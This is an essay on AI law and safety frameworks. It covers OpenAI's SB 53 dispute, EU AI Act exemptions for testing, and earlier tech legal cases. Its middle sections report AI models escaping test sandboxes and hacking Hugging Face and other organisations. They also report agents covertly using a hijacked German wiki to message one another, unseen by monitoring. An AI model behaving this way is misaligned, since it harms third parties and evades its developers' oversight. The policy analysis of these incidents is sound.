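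Later events helped the critics, though not on the February question. In July 2026, two newer OpenAI models spent days hacking another company on their own. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that Johnston argued these models "clearly" had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The incident proves nothing about GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI's own condition for the safeguards had probably been met by July. For Astra, a later model, OpenAI announced that it would monitor every agentic use, including training and evaluation, with a security response that could interrupt risky activity, which is much closer to what its critics had expected in February.

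### Ambiguity that the company wrote

When a court cannot otherwise resolve an ambiguity in a contract, it often reads the words against the party that drafted them. This approach would hurt OpenAI, which wrote the framework alone and could have corrected it at any time in the ten months before the release. But a safety framework is not a contract, and courts tend to be careful about penalizing people who could not have known what a rule required. No court has yet interpreted a framework under SB 53, so it is difficult to predict which consideration would prevail.

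The rule's ambiguity deserves less weight here because OpenAI wrote the rule. The usual reason to excuse someone for misreading an unclear rule is that someone else wrote it. If ambiguity in a company's own framework excused it, developers would benefit from drafting loosely and clarifying later. Developers can also fix unclear wording easily, since SB 53 lets them amend their frameworks if they publish the change and their reasons. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release.

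OpenAI has a stronger defence against the charge of misleading the public. It wrote in the system card's introduction that it was "activating the associated safeguards", which gave too favourable an impression, but it disclosed the narrower reading and the weakness of the internal monitoring in the same document. SB 53 also excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

That candour exposed OpenAI to the complaint. Mowshowitz thought the law was in effect punishing the company for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them. He has a point, because a developer with vaguer promises or a less detailed system card would have given the Midas Project nothing to compare. He also thought the fines were too small to make a company delay a release by even a day.

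Other developers have also read their own rules generously. According to Gallagher, xAI's 2025 framework barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% on the test, reasoning that the limit did not apply to a model made for coding. Google promised new evaluations whenever an update materially increased performance. In February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When questioned, Google initially pointed to its evaluations of the older model.

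OpenAI's framework leaves decisions like these to the company. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints, makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Under SB 53, only a lawsuit by the Attorney General could test OpenAI's reading outside the company. In February the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no lawsuit or penalty over the release appears to have become public by early December 2026.

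The July hack led to a similar argument about the Critical threshold, at which the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Calvin thought the unreleased model had crossed it. Johnston agreed on a plain reading, but conceded that OpenAI might rely on a phrase requiring exploits "of all severity levels". That phrase appears in only one of two alternative tests. Under the other, a model is Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal, which is closer to what happened. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold. The next month it announced that Astra had reached a critical level of cybersecurity risk, and it paused some internal work on the model.

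### Hacks that nobody had to report

The July attack on the AI company Hugging Face began when OpenAI's models escaped an internal test environment. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-outs within days. OpenAI disclosed the incident although SB 53 did not require it to. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, California considered the incident to fall short of the law's reporting threshold.

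The explanation lies in the statute's definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four situations:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

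A developer must report such an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Nobody reported deaths, injuries or close to $1 billion in damage from the July attack, so the first three situations did not apply.

The fourth is the closest because it requires no injury. OpenAI's models got around a control by using a software flaw to leave the test environment, but a regulator would still have to find that the models had deceived OpenAI and that catastrophic risk had materially increased. OpenAI could add that the models were taking part in an evaluation of their hacking skills, but that evaluation was meant to elicit attacks on a test target, not an escape from OpenAI's control. The case for reporting was therefore arguable, but a company that wanted to avoid reporting could have cited several reasons.

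The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* relayed a Politico report that the incident fell outside SB 53's enforcement rules as well as its disclosure rules. This is correct about the hack itself, since SB 53 does not prohibit a model from attacking anyone, but it is less clearly correct about OpenAI's framework. A developer is liable for failing to follow its framework whether or not an incident qualifies for reporting, and the break-out may be evidence that OpenAI had not applied the misalignment safeguards by July. California does not appear to have addressed that question publicly.

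### A letter from fifteen other states

On 3 August 2026 the attorneys general of fifteen states, not including California, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. None of them has the power to enforce SB 53. They asserted in the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law", including laws on consumer protection and data privacy, but they did not name a statute.

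In their letter, the attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of documents, including records of earlier intrusions and of staff complaints about the safeguards around testing. They demanded that it protect whistleblowers, and asked it to stop all internal evaluations that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them safely. The letter is an accusation and not a ruling, so OpenAI could continue the evaluations without disobeying an order. Destroying the documents would be riskier, because a court could penalise OpenAI for it in a later lawsuit.

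The demand to stop testing conflicts with how safety frameworks work, because OpenAI cannot tell whether a model has reached High or Critical without testing its hacking skills. The attorneys general criticised OpenAI for running the July test without the filters that normally block high-risk hacking. But the framework calls for tests that approximate the full capability an attacker could extract, using a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. The stronger criticism is that OpenAI failed to ensure the test environment was sealed.

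### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

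In 2024 OpenAI fought SB 1047, an earlier bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required safety testing of some models before release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In 2025 OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 and supported it only after Newsom had signed it. That year it also warned Newsom in a public letter that young companies often could not afford compliance costs.

Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that costly monitoring under the new proposal could become a "moat" protecting established developers, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary anyway. His worry is premature, because SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The worry would become serious if California extended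 those duties to smaller developers, a possibility the legislature anticipated in the statute's findings.

Calvin welcomed the request because policymakers were still surprised that a model could be dangerous before its release. But he found OpenAI's account of its support for SB 53 "a little funny". Miles Brundage, who once ran policy research at OpenAI, wrote that companies could not complain about an irresponsible race while fighting sensible rules.

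The proposal would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but it would not have resolved the February dispute, because each developer would still write its own framework and interpret it first. OpenAI's position had changed since February, when it maintained that its framework did not yet require safeguards against a misaligned model inside the company. In August it asked the state to make developers monitor their unreleased models.

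OpenAI made the request in the final days of California's legislative session, and Politico said it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. No amendment appears to have followed. Pho reported on 9 September that Wiener thought Newsom should have accepted the original draft. Under the current law, if a developer's unreleased model breaks into another company's systems and nobody is hurt, the developer will usually have no duty to report it to the state.

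## Internal testing and the reach of the EU AI Act

OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July 2026, and on 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its agents had also left test environments and entered other organisations' systems. The Hugging Face attack did not meet California's reporting threshold, but the EU's AI Act imposes wider duties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks (risks of large-scale harm) and report serious incidents. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and lawyers disagree about whether this covers a test that reaches another organisation's network. The European Commission has asked both companies for information. As of early December 2026, it had not announced formal proceedings against either, and no regulator or court had ruled on whether the exemption applies.

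### Released models and internal prototypes

The legal answer depends partly on which models took part. OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model, which it later described as an internal research prototype it had never meant to release. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) counted one of the two as unreleased, so GPT-5.6 Sol was presumably already public. The prototype seems to have mattered more, since OpenAI's later technical report, quoted in Andrš's *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026), gave it "the broadest confirmed role in the incident".

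Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins at three organisations. The break-ins involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and the earliest dated from April, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Anthropic found them by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). On 18 September Google disclosed a similar case involving a Gemini model, according to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026).

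### Two exemptions

Under Article 2, the AI Act applies to companies that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, or that put AI systems into service there. A model is the trained network, and a system is the model plus the software that lets it take instructions and act on them.

Article 2, as quoted by Mishcon de Reya, exempts two kinds of activity from the Act. The science exemption, in paragraph 6, covers models and systems that a company develops and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The pre-market exemption, in paragraph 8, covers "any research, testing or development activity" before a model or system reaches the market or goes into service. Such activity must still comply with other EU law, and the exemption does not cover testing in real world conditions.

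The science exemption probably does not help commercial AI developers much. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) reads it as covering only models built and used solely for science. The Act distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research but defines neither, so Pistillo draws on a similar distinction in the EU's chemicals regulation. That regulation limits scientific research to small quantities under controlled conditions but allows product research at full production scale. By analogy, a small model trained to demonstrate a particular failure would be exempt, while work that improves a company's next product would not. Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect, since some science, such as the Large Hadron Collider, is done on an enormous scale. The GDPR also treats research more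 broadly, including privately funded work.

The pre-market exemption is more useful to developers because it does not depend on a scientific purpose. Recital 25, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act, confirms that product-oriented research and testing are also exempt until the model or system reaches the market or goes into service (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The dispute is therefore mostly about when that happens.

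### When the duties begin

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks that may come from its development, release or use, and protect it against security threats. It must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. In *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Foo lists hacking and AI acting outside human control among the risks providers must address.

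According to the European Commission's guidance on the Act, these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. All the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 happened between those dates. The law already bound both companies, but a defence lawyer could argue that the Commission may not fine anyone for conduct that predates its power to fine. The Commission might avoid this problem by focusing on how the companies have assessed and contained their models since August 2026.

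It is less clear when the obligations begin for an individual model. Recital 97 states that they should apply once the model is on the market, while the Commission told Soares that they run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". These statements can both be true of a model that a company eventually releases, because the release triggers the obligations and one of them is to have managed the risks throughout development. They are harder to reconcile for a model that never reaches the market, because on this reading nothing ever triggers the obligations.

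### The case for an exemption

The developers' best argument is the Act's wording. Paragraph 8 exempts "any" testing before release, with no exception for tests that go badly. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI's prototype fits that description closely. If it was not a general-purpose model under the Act, Article 55 did not apply to it, however dangerous it was.

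The Act's structure supports the same conclusion. Under Article 2, the Act applies to systems once a company puts them into service, but to models only once the company places them on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", organised around when something goes on sale. He saw no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

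The clause on testing in real world conditions does not clearly support the opposite view. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial that a company runs outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data and check that a system meets the Act's requirements. That describes a planned trial with real users, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic were running simulated exercises that reached real systems by accident.

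There is also a policy reason for a broad exemption. Regulators want companies to find out whether a model can hack before they release it, and companies would have a reason to test less if every test exposed them to a fine. Victims could still rely on other EU law, which paragraph 8 keeps in force. Gori mentioned the EU's product liability rules, although under those a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of the product against its will. He questioned whether that defence is enough for AI, or whether a regulator should ask what the company did to prevent the escape.

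### The case that a failed test is a failed risk assessment

The opposing argument is strongest for models that were already public. The exemption covers testing "prior to" a model's placement on the market, and GPT-5.6 Sol was apparently past that point. OpenAI could reply that the version it tested, which it had altered to refuse fewer hacking requests, had never been on the market. But the Commission counts a model's lifecycle from the start of its main training run, which makes the test version part of the released model's lifecycle. The released model also has the ability to break out of a test environment, and its provider has a continuing duty to assess what it can do.

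On this view, the violation would be the judgement made before the test began. A company that runs a capable hacking model in an environment the model can leave has underestimated the risk or overrated its safeguards. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's inquiry gave Bloomberg a similar account, saying the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Under this theory, the Commission would need to show only that the provider of a released model assessed that model's risks badly, not that testing itself is regulated.

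OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. As Pistillo notes, signatories promise to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including development before release, and to continue developing it only if the risks are acceptable. The code covers the disputed period more explicitly than the Act does, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the Act to models the Act leaves out. A broken promise under the code would be good evidence against a company only if Article 55 already applied.

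Under Recital 97, a model counts as being on the market once its provider builds it into one of its own AI systems and puts that system into service. Pistillo argues that this can happen entirely inside a company, for example when staff in Europe start using an internal coding agent in their work. But he thinks testing before any internal use is exempt. On this reading, the status of OpenAI's prototype would depend on whether anyone was using it for ordinary work, and where. After the attack OpenAI restricted the model "from research access", which suggests that its researchers had been using it but does not show what for. Andrš also argues that companies cannot assume that models they keep in-house are out of scope.

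The Commission's guidelines offer another argument for applying the Act to internal testing. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* lists the guidelines' examples of placing a model on the market, which include using it in internal processes that affect the rights of people in the EU. A test that exposed Europeans' personal data might qualify. Stanciuc reported that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU, and this argument would give it a reason to ask. The argument is a stretch, though, because the example seems to be aimed at deliberate uses, such as screening job applicants, and the guidelines do not bind the courts.

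| Model in the test | Is the test exempt? |
|---|---|
| A released model, unchanged | Probably not, because the exemption ends when the model reaches the market |
| A released model, altered for the test | Disputed; the Commission's lifecycle view favours applying the duties |
| An unreleased model that staff already use for work | Disputed; depends on whether internal use in the EU counts as putting a system into service |
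| An unreleased model that only testers use | Probably, unless the test affects people's rights in the EU |

The Commission would therefore have an easier case over GPT-5.6 Sol than over the prototype, even though the prototype did more of the damage.

### What each side has said

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have stated publicly how it reads the exemption. The arguments above come from lawyers and researchers. OpenAI said it never meant to release the prototype, which is relevant to the exemption, but it did not draw a legal conclusion from this. Neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's questions in December.

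Both companies briefed the Commission before going public, but this also reveals little about whether they thought they had a duty to report, because a company that thinks it has none may still want the regulator to hear the news from it first. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not treat a serious incident report as an admission of wrongdoing. A company can thus file one without conceding that the Act applies.

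Soares writes that the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not reported an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language. Soares describes the report as required. OpenAI may have thought the rule did not cover the incident, or it may simply have failed to file, which would be a very different fault.

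The Commission has been more open about its reading. Besides its statement to Soares about the whole life of a model, a spokesperson said in September that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agreed that the legal powers exist and asked for more staff and political support to use them. But the Commission's public statements about its powers are not rulings, and a court could disagree with them.

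### The German wiki

A separate incident exposed a gap in the reporting rule that would remain even if the Act clearly covered testing. In the spring of 2026 OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, calling it a case of misalignment. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, Reuters had established that the company's leaders knew about it weeks before they said anything.

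OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed this but would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported without undue delay. No one has explained which obligation OpenAI was meeting.

The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. In a note on the parallel rule for high-risk systems, Taylor Wessing (2025) lists four reportable outcomes: death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The code of practice adds reporting deadlines, including five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm. As The Next Web pointed out, the agents stole nothing and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so no deadline clearly applied. The Commission could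 perhaps call the takeover of somebody's website a cybersecurity breach, but it has not said so publicly.

A rule based on harm works less well for AI agents than for most products, where misbehavior that hurts no one is usually a matter for the manufacturer. A regulator would want to hear that agents had spent two months communicating through a channel their developer had not given them, because the next case might cause harm. The incident report template the Commission published in November 2025 does not solve this, since a company uses it only after deciding that it has something to report.

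The pre-market exemption could create another gap. If the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released, the company might have had no duty to report even if the agents had caused damage. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has publicly addressed this. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

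Even under a clear duty to report, a company can report only the incidents it notices, and none of the monitoring in place caught the agents on the wiki. OpenAI said in September that it was past time for the industry to agree on standards for reporting such events, and promised a disclosure framework within weeks. To be useful, the framework would have to make clear whether OpenAI will report misbehaviour that does no measurable damage.

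### From talks to formal requests

The Commission first responded informally. On 31 July, officials told reporters that they were in talks with both companies, and one said they would see whether to "follow up more formally" (Foo). The same day, the Commission announced 38 additional staff for the AI Office (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). Until then, 40 of the office's 140 staff had worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

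The Commission's enforcement powers took effect two days later. It can now demand information and access to models, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. It can also fine a provider for refusing corrective measures or supplying incomplete information.

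Some of these powers are poorly suited to the summer's incidents. The Commission cannot recall a prototype that nobody outside OpenAI had, and OpenAI said it had already deactivated the model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can always say it has fixed the problem or moved to a different model. He thought regulators should specify what they could require in future, such as cutting a model off from the internet until its developer has solved the safety problem.

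By late September the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests were not accusations. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said on 9 October that they covered external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the Commission was by then investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Both had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, repeated these details from Euronews without confirming them independently, and reported that some lawyers thought the research exemption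 put testing outside the Act's reach.

The Commission has since confirmed that it sent the requests, but not its reported opinion of the earlier documents. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

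Nothing has been decided, and the Commission has not announced that it will open proceedings. Opening them would not establish that either company broke the law. To fine either company, the Commission would have to show that Article 55 applied to the models involved and that the company had failed to comply with it. The company could then challenge the fine before the EU's courts, which have not yet interpreted either exemption.

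## Why the readings failed

The two disputes of 2026 are still undecided. In the others, regulators and courts rejected two readings outright and split on three. An Italian court annulled the ruling against OpenAI, and the only court to consider Meta's reading did not reject it.

| Dispute | Company's reading | First ruling | Years from practice to ruling | Cost | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
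| Facebook, face recognition | The Illinois law does not cover templates made from photographs | May 2016, rejected | 5 | Settlements of $650 million and $1.4 billion | Mixed: settled for users, upheld for non-users on another argument |
| DeepMind and the Royal Free | Testing an app is direct care, so patients had consented | July 2017, rejected | Under 2 | No fine; an undertaking and an audit | Rejected |
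| Clearview AI | Public photographs are free to use, and European law does not apply | August 2021, free speech defence rejected at an early stage | 2 or more | Over €100 million in European fines, with no payment reported | Mixed; British appeal pending |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT in Italy | The GDPR did not apply before launch, and legitimate interests justified training afterwards | March 2023, interim block | Under 1 (2 to the fine) | €15 million, later cancelled | Annulled |
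| Meta, users' posts | Legitimate interests justify training | May 2025, upheld | None; the ruling came first | Eleven months' delay | Upheld, in urgent proceedings only |
| Ross, Westlaw headnotes | Copying to train a search tool is fair use | September 2023, left to a jury | 3 or more | The company closed, blaming the lawsuit | Rejected on appeal |
| Anthropic, books | Training is fair use and excuses every earlier copy | June 2025, split | 4 | Settlement of $1.5 billion | Mixed: training upheld, pirated library rejected |
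| OpenAI, safety framework | High cybersecurity capability triggers misalignment safeguards only alongside long-range autonomy | None | No ruling after 10 months | None so far | Undecided |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, escaped tests | Testing before release is exempt (lawyers argue this; the companies have not) | None | No ruling after 8 months | None so far | Undecided |

The three largest payments were all American settlements. Illinois law and copyright law set damages per person or per work, so the total grows with the size of the database, while the GDPR caps fines at a share of turnover.

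The readings may have failed because the law was unsettled, or because the company read an exemption too broadly, assumed the law did not apply across a border, or asked the legal question too late. The company may also have calculated that a penalty would cost less than waiting, or its staff may have been biased in its favor. More than one explanation can apply to the same company, but each would leave different evidence.

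### How open the law was

If the law was unsettled, people with no stake in the outcome should have disagreed about it, and in copyright the judges did. Judge Bibas thought in 2023 that a jury could accept Ross's reading, but by 2025 he thought no jury could. Judges Alsup and Chhabria, ruling two days apart in the same court, disagreed about piracy and about lost sales. There is also some evidence of this in the Royal Free case. Caldicott conceded that there was little case law on implied consent, and a High Court judge later thought that some of DeepMind's uses of the records were direct care.

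Facebook's argument about photographs fits less well, because all four federal rulings on it by 2018 went against the companies. OpenAI's privacy notice does not fit at all, because a lawyer could have seen without a court ruling that it left out the people whose data came from the web.

Legal uncertainty also explains why a company could lose, but not why it went ahead. A company that doubts its reading of the law can wait, ask a regulator or find another way to do the same thing. Ross could have written its questions from free court opinions, and Anthropic could have bought books, as it later did.

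### Exemptions and creative compliance

Companies defended several of these practices by reading an exemption so broadly that little of the rule would have remained. Facebook's reading of the photograph exclusion would have removed most face recognition from a law about face scans. The hospital's reasoning would have allowed DeepMind to hold the records of every NHS patient. Clearview claimed that an exclusion meant for governments also applied to it.

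In *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (2001), the sociologist Doreen McBarnet describes a more deliberate form of this among taxpayers and accountants. She calls it "creative compliance", which means obeying the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. Her example is the "orphan subsidiary". British law in the 1980s made a parent company include a subsidiary's debts in its accounts. A company counted as a subsidiary if the parent either owned more than half of its shares or controlled who sat on its board. So the parent would take exactly half of the shares and let its bank take the rest. Each appointed half of the directors, but the parent's directors had two votes for every one of the bank's. The parent controlled the company and could still leave its debts out. Parliament replaced the tests with a broader definition in 1989.

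In McBarnet's cases, lawyers studied the wording of the law first and designed the transaction around it. Most AI developers seem to have designed the product first and studied the wording later. Facebook launched the same feature across the United States, and nothing suggests that anyone shaped it to fit an exclusion in Illinois law. Anthropic's practice of scanning books and destroying the paper copies is closer to what McBarnet describes, but Judge Alsup upheld it on a narrower ground than the one Anthropic offered, so the company may not have planned it that way. A better example is probably the thin second framework that Anthropic published to satisfy SB 53, which nobody appears to have challenged in court.

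McBarnet found that creative readings of the law often succeed simply because nobody contests them. Even a reading that loses has some value, because it is hard to accuse a company of fraud if it had a legal argument.

She also found that creative compliance does best under precise rules, because lawyers can treat their wording as a recipe. The AI disputes partly support this. The closest arguments about wording were over Illinois's list of excluded items, the EU's definition of a model and the table in OpenAI's own framework. Under the broad standards of fair use and legitimate interests, companies argued about purpose and harm. The two clearest successes, Meta's training on posts and Anthropic's training on books, came under those standards.

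A stretched exemption is weak evidence of why a company acted. Once a law plainly covers a practice, an exemption is one of the few arguments left, so the company's lawyers will find one whatever the company believed at the start.

### Laws that stop at a border

Facebook pointed to its servers outside Illinois, Clearview to its lack of a European office, and OpenAI to the months before Europeans were using ChatGPT. If these companies had relied on borders from the start, they would probably have treated places differently. Facebook could switch features off state by state but left Tag Suggestions on in Illinois. Clearview blocked some Illinois photographs only after people sued it. In both cases, lawyers seem to have come up with the border argument afterwards. OpenAI's account is more plausible because its lawyers started on the assessment in the weeks after the launch.

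Regulators and courts have mostly rejected the reading that a country's law does not reach work done abroad, although the Italian regulator accepted that the GDPR did not cover OpenAI's training before launch. The reading has worked much better in practice, because a company can be wrong about whether a foreign law applies and still be right that nobody will manage to enforce it. No European authority has reported a payment from Clearview, and OpenAI escaped its fine because the case belonged in another country. Getty dropped its main claim against Stability AI because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain.

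The explanation has nothing to offer on the Royal Free, Ross, Anthropic's books or OpenAI's framework, which were all domestic disputes.

### The date on the assessment

Dated documents are the best evidence of whether a company examined the legal question in time. The Royal Free began its privacy assessment nine days after signing the contract. OpenAI drafted its first impact assessment for ChatGPT twelve weeks after launch. In February 2026, ten months after publishing its safety framework, OpenAI reported that it had "recently realized" the framework was ambiguous.

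Meta also benefited from asking the regulator first. It was delayed by eleven months but could then train on its users' posts. X trained first and had to give up data it had already used.

Asking early about the law is not enough. The Royal Free's second assessment, written after the regulators had become involved, still did not ask whether testing was direct care. Anthropic had become wary of pirated books "for legal reasons" but kept them anyway. The lack of a public document is also weak evidence that nobody considered the law, since privilege keeps most legal advice secret. No public record shows whether Facebook considered the law before its 2011 launch.

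### What a penalty costs against waiting

A company might understand the legal risk and decide to take it. Suppose that acting now instead of waiting for legal certainty earns it 100 million. Even a certain fine of 15 million would leave it 85 million better off, so the fine would not deter it. With a liability of 1,500 million, the expected loss (the liability multiplied by its probability) exceeds the gain if the probability is above 100 ÷ 1,500, or about 6.7%.

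The two penalties are about the size of OpenAI's Italian fine and Anthropic's settlement. The figure for the gain is invented, because none of these companies has published one.

A company loses only if somebody challenges the practice and the challenge succeeds. If people challenge one such practice in ten and the company would lose half of the cases, its chance of losing is 5%, and it does better by acting early. If they challenge one in five, the chance is 10%, and it does better by waiting.

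| Penalty | Chance above which waiting is better |
|---|---|
| Fine of 15 million | None; acting early always pays |
| Liability of 1,500 million, due at once | 6.7% |
| The same liability, due in four years, with money worth 10% less each year of delay | 10.2% |
| The same liability, for a company with only 225 million to lose | 44% |

Fines deter less when they are delayed or when the company has little money. The last row uses class lawyers' valuation of Clearview. Its owners cannot lose more than the company is worth, which helps explain why large fines have had so little effect on it.

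Regulators can also order a company to delete data, and Clearview fears such an order more than a fine it can ignore. The Italian regulator did not order OpenAI to delete data, so the €15 million fine was most of the company's sanction.

Some companies build such calculations into their plans. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, the law professors Barry and Pollman (2016) use the title phrase to mean entering a business in which changing the law is a significant part of the plan. Their main example is Uber, which launched in cities whose taxi rules seemed to forbid it, grew quickly and then called on its customers for support. When Virginia ordered Uber to stop, the company sent its users the contact details of the official involved. Hundreds of them wrote to the official, lobbyists pressed Uber's case, and the state soon told its staff not to interfere with Uber's drivers. Barry and Pollman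 write that whether such a company's reading of the law is correct "is not a first-order concern".

Barry and Pollman expect the strategy to work where the penalty is a fine on the company. Uber paid its drivers' fines in Paris, while mobile payment companies were more careful in American states where running an unlicensed money transfer business can mean prison. They also expect the strategy to fail before federal judges, who serve for life and do not depend on popular support. Napster, the file-sharing service, and Aereo, which streamed broadcast television, both went bankrupt after losing copyright cases in federal court. American disputes over AI training are also copyright cases in federal court, and popularity has not visibly helped the defendants.

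Few of the AI cases look like Uber's. Meta paused its training when the Irish regulator asked, and Facebook eventually closed its face recognition system. OpenAI met most of the Italian regulator's conditions within weeks, and described its growth as a surprise. Clearview has been more defiant, calling the Dutch fine unenforceable, but it told a British tribunal that it had no European customers left, so it did not grow too big to ban there. AI companies do lobby, and the EU's member states now propose to write the developers' view of legitimate interests into the GDPR, but asking for a new law after a dispute does not necessarily mean that a company planned to break the old one.

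Nobody has produced an internal document in which one of these companies weighed a penalty against a gain, so the best guide is the costs themselves, and they do not always fit that explanation. The damages Facebook risked in Illinois were about $7 billion at the lower rate. Even if the feature had been worth $100 million there, which seems generous for photo tags in one state, a 1.4% chance of paying in full would have made asking for consent the better choice. Cost might explain Anthropic's downloads, since at an assumed $20 each, the seven million pirated files would have cost at most $140 million to buy, which a new company in 2021 could hardly spare. But it does not explain why Anthropic kept the files after deciding not to train on them, when they earned it little and still exposed it to damages.

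### People who judge their own case

The best-known experiments on this use a lawsuit over a road accident. One student plays a motorcyclist suing for $100,000, and another plays the driver being sued. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knows the other has read them. They have half an hour to settle, and each pays $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they fail, the driver pays what a judge awarded after reading the same pages, which was $30,560. Before negotiating, each student guesses the award and is rewarded for a close guess. In early versions, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged almost twice the defendants'.

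One version of the experiment, described in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), changed only when students learned their role. Some learned it before they read the case, and the others after they had read it and made their guess. Fewer of the students who knew their role first reached a settlement. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997), a review of this work, concluded that people who already have a side read the evidence selectively.

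Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) then tested a possible remedy in *Creating Convergence*. They had 98 business students negotiate the same case in 49 pairs and asked half of the pairs to write down the weaknesses of their own side before negotiating.

| | Ordinary instructions (26 pairs) | Listed own weaknesses first (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two guesses of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
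| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Just telling people about the bias had failed in earlier attempts. They expected their opponent to be biased but thought they were immune.

The effect is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Only ten of the 49 pairs failed to settle, so the percentages rest on very few people. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on the order of events under stricter laboratory conditions. They again found fewer settlements among people who knew their role first, but the difference was substantially smaller, and their statistical analysis gave most of the weight to no effect. They still counted the replication as a success.

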